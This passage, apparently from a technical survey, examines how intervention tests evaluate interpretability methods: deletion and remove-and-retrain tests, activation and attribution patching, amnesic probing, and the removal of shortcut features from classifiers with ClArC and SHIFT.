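| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the figures for BERT and for people well aligned, but BERT gave service almost 50% more weight than people did. Good service may accompany good food in ordinary reviews, and a model could then treat one as a sign of the other. The comparison is only approximate because the figures for people cover the whole collection, including the training texts.

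The pairs can also test explanation methods. Let $E(x, c')$ be a method's estimate of how the output for review $x$ would change if an aspect took the value $c'$, and let $x'$ be the review that a person rewrote in that way. The method's error over a set $D$ of pairs is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\text{Dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\ E(x,c')\big),$$

where Dist is one of three measures of distance, which compare the direction of the two changes, their size, or both.

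Abraham and colleagues compared six methods, including TCAV and a version of SHAP for concepts, with a simple baseline. The baseline finds a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews. No method beat the baseline on any of the three measures, and only two matched it on any. The baseline does have one advantage over TCAV and the version of SHAP, because it uses information about which change the person made and they do not. But the methods were supposed to add to what one can learn from comparing similar reviews, and most did not.

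Human editors often had to rewrite much of a review to change a single aspect, so other properties, such as length or tone, may have changed too.

### Deletion tests

Researchers also use interventions to test attribution maps. If a map is faithful, deleting its highest-ranked pixels should harm the prediction more than deleting other pixels. A deletion test replaces the top 10% of pixels with a neutral value, then the top 20% and so on, and records how quickly accuracy falls. Binder and colleagues ran a test of this kind by blurring the image regions with the highest scores in each map.

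Removing pixels can create a serious problem because the resulting picture is an off-distribution input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on pictures altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, so much of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar appearance of the pictures.

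Hooker and colleagues also constructed a dataset with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first, yet deleting features in that order quickly lowered a trained linear model's accuracy. They conclude that the deletion test wrongly gave a bad ranking a good score. But the result can also be read as correct about the model, which did depend on the uninformative features, even though the ranking was wrong about which features predict the label. All 16 features contain a common source of noise, and the model uses the uninformative ones to cancel it, which makes them suppressor variables like those Wilming and colleagues studied.

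### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in which the network has a chance to get used to the missing pixels:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
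4. Repeat for other percentages and compare the results with those of removing random pixels.

A good map should lower the new network's accuracy more than random removal does. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for every setting. The results for ImageNet after removing 90% of the pixels include the following:

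| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal at almost every percentage of pixels removed. One reason is that the ranking used signed scores, so pixels with strongly negative scores came last even if they mattered. Squaring the scores made these three methods slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the input and then averages them, did far better, as did VarGrad.

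The shape of the removed area may explain much of this advantage. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo removed half of each photograph in a bird collection without using a map. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so scattered gaps remove little information, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects and that the weaker methods removed more scattered pixels.

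Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a later test designed to correct other faults in ROAR, in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar pattern on small photographs. Removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not reduce accuracy after retraining. Grad-CAM's smoother maps scored much better, and smoothing the paper's own maps brought their scores to about the same level as Grad-CAM's.

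A more basic objection is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. Suppose that every horse photograph has a tag and that a network relies only on the tag. A faithful map highlights the tag, so ROAR deletes the tag from every picture and trains a new network. The new network learns to recognise the horse's shape and may be just as accurate, so the faithful map appears to have failed. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR measures how well a method finds the important features of a dataset more than how well it explains a particular network.

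Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original and that one redundant feature can hide the effect of removing another. They reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, and that testing several percentages of removed pixels should reveal when the last redundant feature disappears. This is a reasonable defence of ROAR as a rough comparison of methods. But someone looking for a Clever Hans predictor needs to know whether the existing network uses the shortcut or the object, which are redundant by definition.

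### Missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied the same difficulty in text but disagreed with Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong. They argue that if a trained model's confidence drops when words are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs might have answered differently, but it would be a different model. In their view, the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, while its output on an unfamiliar input depends heavily on chance factors such as its random initial weights.

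Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a mask, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. The mask did not appear in the training data for this task, so what the model learned from that data does not determine its output for the mask. Suppose two models give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. The importance of "good" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

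Their remedy is to train the model on each text and on a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. Without such training, the results depended heavily on how words were removed. Using the mask or making the model ignore the missing words did the least harm. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model was often more than 10 points worse, perhaps because the new words added evidence of their own.

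The training also changed the results of deletion tests. One common measure, sufficiency, is how much confidence the model loses when it is given only the words that an explanation selects. Hase and colleagues tried many random selections for each text and kept the best. On a dataset of sentence pairs, ordinary models were on average 1.5 points more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text, while models trained on damaged texts were 15.4 points less confident. The explanations had looked better than they were on the ordinary models, because it is easy to find a fragment that makes a model without this training give an extreme answer.

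Unlike ROAR, this approach explains the same model that people will use, if its developers use the new training from the start. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot use this approach, because retraining would replace the model under investigation.

### Searching for the edit

Deletion tests take their candidate features from a map, while in a matched-pair test the tester has to think of the feature first. For example, nobody would have swapped the padding around the aeroplane photographs without some reason to suspect it. Counterfactual explainers, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* describes as an alternative to attribution methods, rely less on the tester's ideas because they search for an edit that changes the prediction. Given a photograph that a model labels "not smiling", a counterfactual explainer looks for a similar one that the model labels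 "smiling". The model is probably using the right feature if the two photographs differ at the mouth, but it may be using a shortcut if they differ mainly in something else.

The search needs restrictions, because an almost invisible change to many pixels can also alter a prediction, as it did with the panda that VGG-16 classified as a fur hat. The edited picture should look realistic, the change should be large enough to see, and ideally it should involve only one concept. These requirements can conflict. A face generator trained mostly on smiling people with raised cheeks and narrowed eyes may change the smile, cheeks and eyes together, and the tester then needs separate edits to find out which of them the model used.

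## Interventions inside the model

Editing a picture can change everything the network computes from the altered pixels. If painting over a tag lowers the "horse" score, the tag probably mattered, but the test does not locate the part of the network that responded to it. Some cues are also hard to edit cleanly. A biography can reveal a person's gender through dozens of small word choices, and changing them all produces a different text. Researchers can instead leave the input unchanged and alter the network's activations to test whether its internal representation of a cue drives its output.

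### Ablation and activation patching

Suppose someone suspects that a horse classifier relies on a tag in the photograph, and has found a neuron that responds to tags. The simplest test is an ablation. The tester runs the classifier on a tagged photograph, sets the neuron's activation to zero or to its average over many photographs, runs the later layers, and measures how much the "horse" score changes.

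Activation patching takes the replacement value from another input:

1. Run the classifier on the tagged photograph and record the score.
2. Run it on a photograph without the tag, ideally an edited copy of the same one, and store the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on the tagged photograph again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with the stored value.
4. Compare the scores from steps 1 and 3.
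5. Repeat with other neurons in the same layer as a control, since any disturbance may move the score a little.

For an input $x$ with activation $a$, and a second input with activation $a'$, the effect of the patch is

$$I = f(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - f(x),$$

which is negative if the score falls. The patch can also go the other way, with the activation from the tagged photograph inserted into a run on the untagged one. As Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, explain, inserting the activation tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while overwriting it tests whether it is necessary. As with removing and adding a tag, the two results can differ.

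The replacement value can decide the result. In the watermark example from the beginning, the score was $f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-w) + 0.2h$. The term $a = \text{ReLU}(1-w)$ is the activation of a neuron that is 1 when there is no watermark and 0 when there is a strong one. For the picture with $w = 2$ and $h = 1$, the score is 1.2, and three reasonable interventions on this neuron give three answers:

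| Replacement value | New activation | New score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Average, if a fifth of the pictures have the watermark | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Value from a picture without the watermark | 1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

Setting the neuron to zero does nothing because it is already zero, so a tester who tried only that would miss the model's dependence on the watermark. Setting it to its average of 0.8 has a different problem, because no picture gives this neuron that activation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that prefer patching because it uses only values that the component takes on actual inputs. Patching can still produce an unusual combination of activations, because one comes from one picture and the rest from another.

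A small effect from patching a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant. Other neurons may carry the same cue, and later components sometimes compensate for the change.

### Probes and amnesic probing

To find out whether a network represents a cue, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the cue from the network's activations. If a probe can tell tagged photographs from untagged ones using a late layer's activations, that layer contains information about the tag, but the network may not use it.

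Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the use of information by removing it. They train a linear probe for a property and then delete the directions in the activations that the probe relies on. For a single direction, given by a vector $u$ of length 1, the activations $h$ become

$$h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

The researchers then train a new probe on what is left, delete its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they run the rest of the network on the stripped activations. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

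They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model predicted the right word. In the setting below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
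| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. By contrast, removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, although six is a small sample.

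Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence is poor. The activations have only 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones also ruins the predictions. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, accuracy was 4.67% after both the real and the random removal, which counts as no evidence by their own rule. In another control, they gave the removed labels back to the model and fine-tuned its output layer. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level or higher for the other properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

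A negative result also has limits. The model may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, and the method removes only what a linear probe can find. If deleting all linear traces of a tag from the last layer has no effect, that rules out one form of reliance on the tag in that layer, but not in the whole network.

### Gradients along a concept direction

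TCAV, which some participants used in the experiment with dog-breed classifiers, combines a probe with a gradient. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes its construction. The tester collects pictures that show a concept, such as a tag, and pictures that do not. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer, and its weights form a vector $v$ that points from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is then the slope in that direction:

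$$v \cdot \nabla_a f = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(a + \epsilon v) - f(a)}{\epsilon}.$$

The slope can show whether the output responds to this direction, which a probe alone cannot. Like any gradient, though, the slope is zero where the score has levelled off, as happened with the strong watermark.

The vector also encodes every difference between the two sets of pictures, intended or not. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* reports an example from ImageNet's "stole" class (a stole is a kind of shawl). The researchers wanted a direction for the rounded corners of some photographs, but all the photographs with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. When they suppressed the direction in an early layer, the corners lost relevance in the LRP maps. When they suppressed it in a late layer, mainly the stole lost relevance, and the corners gained some.

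### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, and large language models have too many components for this. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass.

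The derivation is short. Treat the output as a function of one activation and expand it around the value $a$ that the activation has on the original input:

$$f(a') = f(a) + (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a' - a)^2\, f''(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ lies somewhere between $a$ and $a'$. Dropping the last term leaves

$$I \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

This approximation is gradient times input, with an activation in place of a pixel and the other input's activation in place of a baseline of zero. Its error is the dropped term, which is zero if the output is linear between $a$ and $a'$ and grows with the curvature and the square of the change. The gradient and the intervention therefore agree when the model is nearly linear over the change, but can disagree completely otherwise.

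Both cases occur in the watermark neuron. Its input is $z = 1 - w$ and its output is $a = \text{ReLU}(z)$. Replacing the output with its value from a picture without a watermark changes $a$ from 0 to 1. The gradient of the score with respect to $a$ is −1, so the estimate is −1.0, which equals the true effect. Replacing the input instead changes $z$ from −1 to 1. The true effect is again −1.0, but the gradient with respect to $z$ is 0, so the estimate is 0. This estimate is wrong because the bend in the ReLU lies between $z$ and the score. Kramár and colleagues measured neurons after the nonlinearity because the remaining computation is closer to linear.

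In transformers, the same failure occurs in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector for each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the results into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of the comparison $z$, namely $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If a patch lowers $z$ from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.02. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows, which takes less computation than two further forward passes.

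Estimates can also fail when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. A 5% error that puts the indirect effect at −0.9975 reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, setting that layer's gradient to zero to interrupt the cancellation, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

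### How well the estimates work

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest true effects by exact patching, checking candidates in order of their estimated effects. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than the alternatives, which included checking components in random order and patching them in groups. The two corrections usually reduced the number further. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated texts, and it missed a small minority of the important components.

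Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates rank components, not how close they are to the true effects. They did not count false alarms, because exact patching would expose them. Misses are more serious for someone looking for a shortcut in the model, since nobody checks a component with a low estimate. To check for misses, the researchers propose patching random groups of the components that were left out and calculating a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

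The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, asks whether the components that a method selects can reproduce the model's behaviour together. One of its tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". A method scores every connection between components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring share $k$ of them as a circuit $C_k$ and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a different sentence. If $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, the faithfulness of the circuit is

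$$F_k = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the whole model. The final score is the area between $F_k$ and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| How connections were scored | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
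|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| With integrated gradients, between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients, between the two activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching, average as replacement | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Attribution patching, learned replacement | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

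The estimates did much better than chance. Averaging the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does, helped most where the plain gradient did poorly. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that because exact patching is so slow, they ran it on too few examples. They add that it measures the effect of removing each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The approximations share this limitation, so it cannot easily explain why they did better.

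The last two rows compare replacement values. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, using averages instead of values from a different sentence made the score about ten times worse. Mueller and colleagues expected some difference, because the final evaluation also uses values from a different sentence, which favours circuits found the same way. The comparison does not show that averages are wrong, but anyone who reports which components matter should also report what replaced them.

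Newer work has refined the estimates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods and dropping components with unstable contributions were particularly effective. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradient in the benchmark's best attribution methods with RelP, a technique based on LRP, and reports that it worked well on Llama 3.1 for connections between large modules.

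### Removing a shortcut from a trained model

If an attribution method has found the internal representation of a shortcut, deleting that representation should make the classifier less sensitive to the shortcut while preserving its ability to do the intended task. The deletion therefore tests the attribution and may also repair the classifier.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* does this for images with Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). People first identify a suspicious group of pictures with SpRAy, the method that clusters attribution maps, and then train a linear classifier to find the direction $v$ that separates affected pictures from clean ones. One version, P-ClArC, adds a step to the network that changes the activations $a$ to

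$$a - \big(v \cdot (a - \bar z)\big)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\bar z$ is the average activation of clean pictures. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$, $a = (3, 5)$ and $\bar z = (0.5, 4)$, the result is $(0.5, 5)$. Everything along the artifact's direction moves to the value typical of clean pictures, and the rest stays as it was. The other version, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to training examples of every class and continues training, so that it no longer predicts the label.

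The researchers tested A-ClArC on handwritten digits after colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit. The original networks were about 99% accurate on test pictures in which the same share of that digit was coloured. When every test picture was coloured, some networks fell to about 10%, the score a network gets by always answering with the digit originally coloured. After A-ClArC, all the networks were close to 99% accurate on the coloured pictures.

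The results on ImageNet were mixed. As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the same network further on unaltered pictures, for the same length of time. They then added each artifact to all the test pictures. With the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network kept about 50%. With a watermark from photographs of garbage trucks, neither network lost much accuracy. LRP maps had given that watermark high relevance, which suggested a shortcut, yet adding it had little effect. The two findings are compatible if the network uses the watermark only alongside other signs of a truck. Testing this would have required removing the watermark from the truck photographs.

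P-ClArC requires no further training of the network, but the evidence for it is partly circular. In one test, the researchers took a direction linked to the heads of mannequins wearing stoles and added it to the activations of pictures from other classes. The average score of the correct class, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score of "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC returned them to 0.87 and 0.11. It was almost certain to do so because it removes the same direction that the researchers had added, as they acknowledge. The coloured digits provide a better test because the researchers changed the pictures rather than the activations. P-ClArC improved accuracy on the digits, while deleting a random direction made it much worse.

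Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, present a similar method for text. Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to write an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

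Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it activates, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder does not capture. People rated these features as considerably easier to interpret than neurons.

Marks and colleagues estimate each feature's effect with attribution patching or a more accurate version based on integrated gradients, and connect the most important features in a graph. They check the graph by replacing everything outside it with average values. When Pythia-70M chose between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of its performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half. Deleting only a few of the features eliminated the model's ability to do the task.

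They used the same tools to remove a shortcut from a classifier of professions. Its training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Estimate which features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
2. Read examples of text that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, many of them related to gender.
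3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier a little more on the original data.

They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matches the person's gender, where 50% means no relation. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
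|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ablation produced most of the improvement. The comparison with neurons is strong because it favored the neurons, which the researchers chose with the help of the balanced labels that SHIFT never used.

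Marks and colleagues do not report the effect of removing 55 of the 67 features at random. They also made the judgements themselves, knowing that gender was the unwanted cue, so it is uncertain how well SHIFT works for people who don't know what the shortcut is. The autoencoders leave 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a shortcut represented in that remainder would not appear in the list of features.

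Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods locate a particular variable inside a language model, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. That test required the features to match a variable the researchers had specified beforehand, whereas SHIFT needs only features that a person can read and sort.

### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Researchers can search for a direction that changes the output as they predict when patched, instead of choosing a neuron or a feature. One such method, distributed alignment search, uses supervised gradient descent to adjust the direction until patching it has the predicted effect.

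Mueller and colleagues used patching to study how language models answer multiple-choice questions. They took an activation from a second question, which used different answer letters and had its correct answer in a different position, and patched it into the model's run on the original question. If the activation represents the position, the model should give the letter at the second question's correct position in the original question. If it represents the letter, the model should give the second question's correct letter. In the best layer of Llama 3.1, patching a learned set of directions for the position produced the predicted answer 84% of the time, and patching a set for the letter did so 99% of the time. This test is more demanding than checking whether the output changes, because the hypothesis has to predict the new answer.

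Even so, a successful patch may not show what the model normally does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The network turns an input $x$ into the activations $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The third unit therefore carries the input to the output. The first unit also varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

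The activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ for the input $x = 1$ and $(5, 0, 5)$ for $x = 5$. Patching the first two units from the second input into the first gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output is still 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between those two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, adds $(2, 2, 0)$, because the activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$. The activations become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because the difference in the disconnected first unit has switched on the dormant second unit, but the result is the same as if the direction represented the input.

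Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with names. Earlier research had concluded that one of the model's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, contributed little to this task. Makelov's team trained one direction in that layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, to transfer information about the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger reduction reverses it.

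| Place of the patch | Everything there | Learned direction only | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, which would be expected if that part was activating a dormant part. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses this direction.

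Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports. The original paper offers some support for this. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels "illusory" and "working" are partly arbitrary in their three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates turns the illusory direction into the working one. They counter that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. The disagreement matters less for controlling a model's output, which the patch does, than for testing whether its ordinary predictions rest on a shortcut. An effect that appears only under the patch would wrongly suggest that they do.

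*Whose Effect Is It?* finds that learned patches can have larger effects than patching the whole state at the same place, as happened with both of Makelov and colleagues' directions, including the one they validated. A larger effect is therefore a reason to suspect a patch, but not proof that it is misleading. The size of the change does not help identify misleading patches either. If $\Delta$ is the natural difference between two activation vectors and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the patch adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, which can never be longer than $\Delta$. In the three-unit network, the natural difference $(4, 0, 4)$ has length 5.7, while the misleading patch has length only 2.8.

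The risk is greatest when testers optimise a direction to change the output. A direction trained to turn "horse" into "not a horse" may succeed through a pathway that tags never activate. P-ClArC and TCAV find their directions by separating pictures with and without the artifact, which does not favour dormant pathways. They can still find a direction that the model does not use. Testers can check for this by patching the direction between ordinary pictures with and without the tag, then patching the whole layer for comparison.
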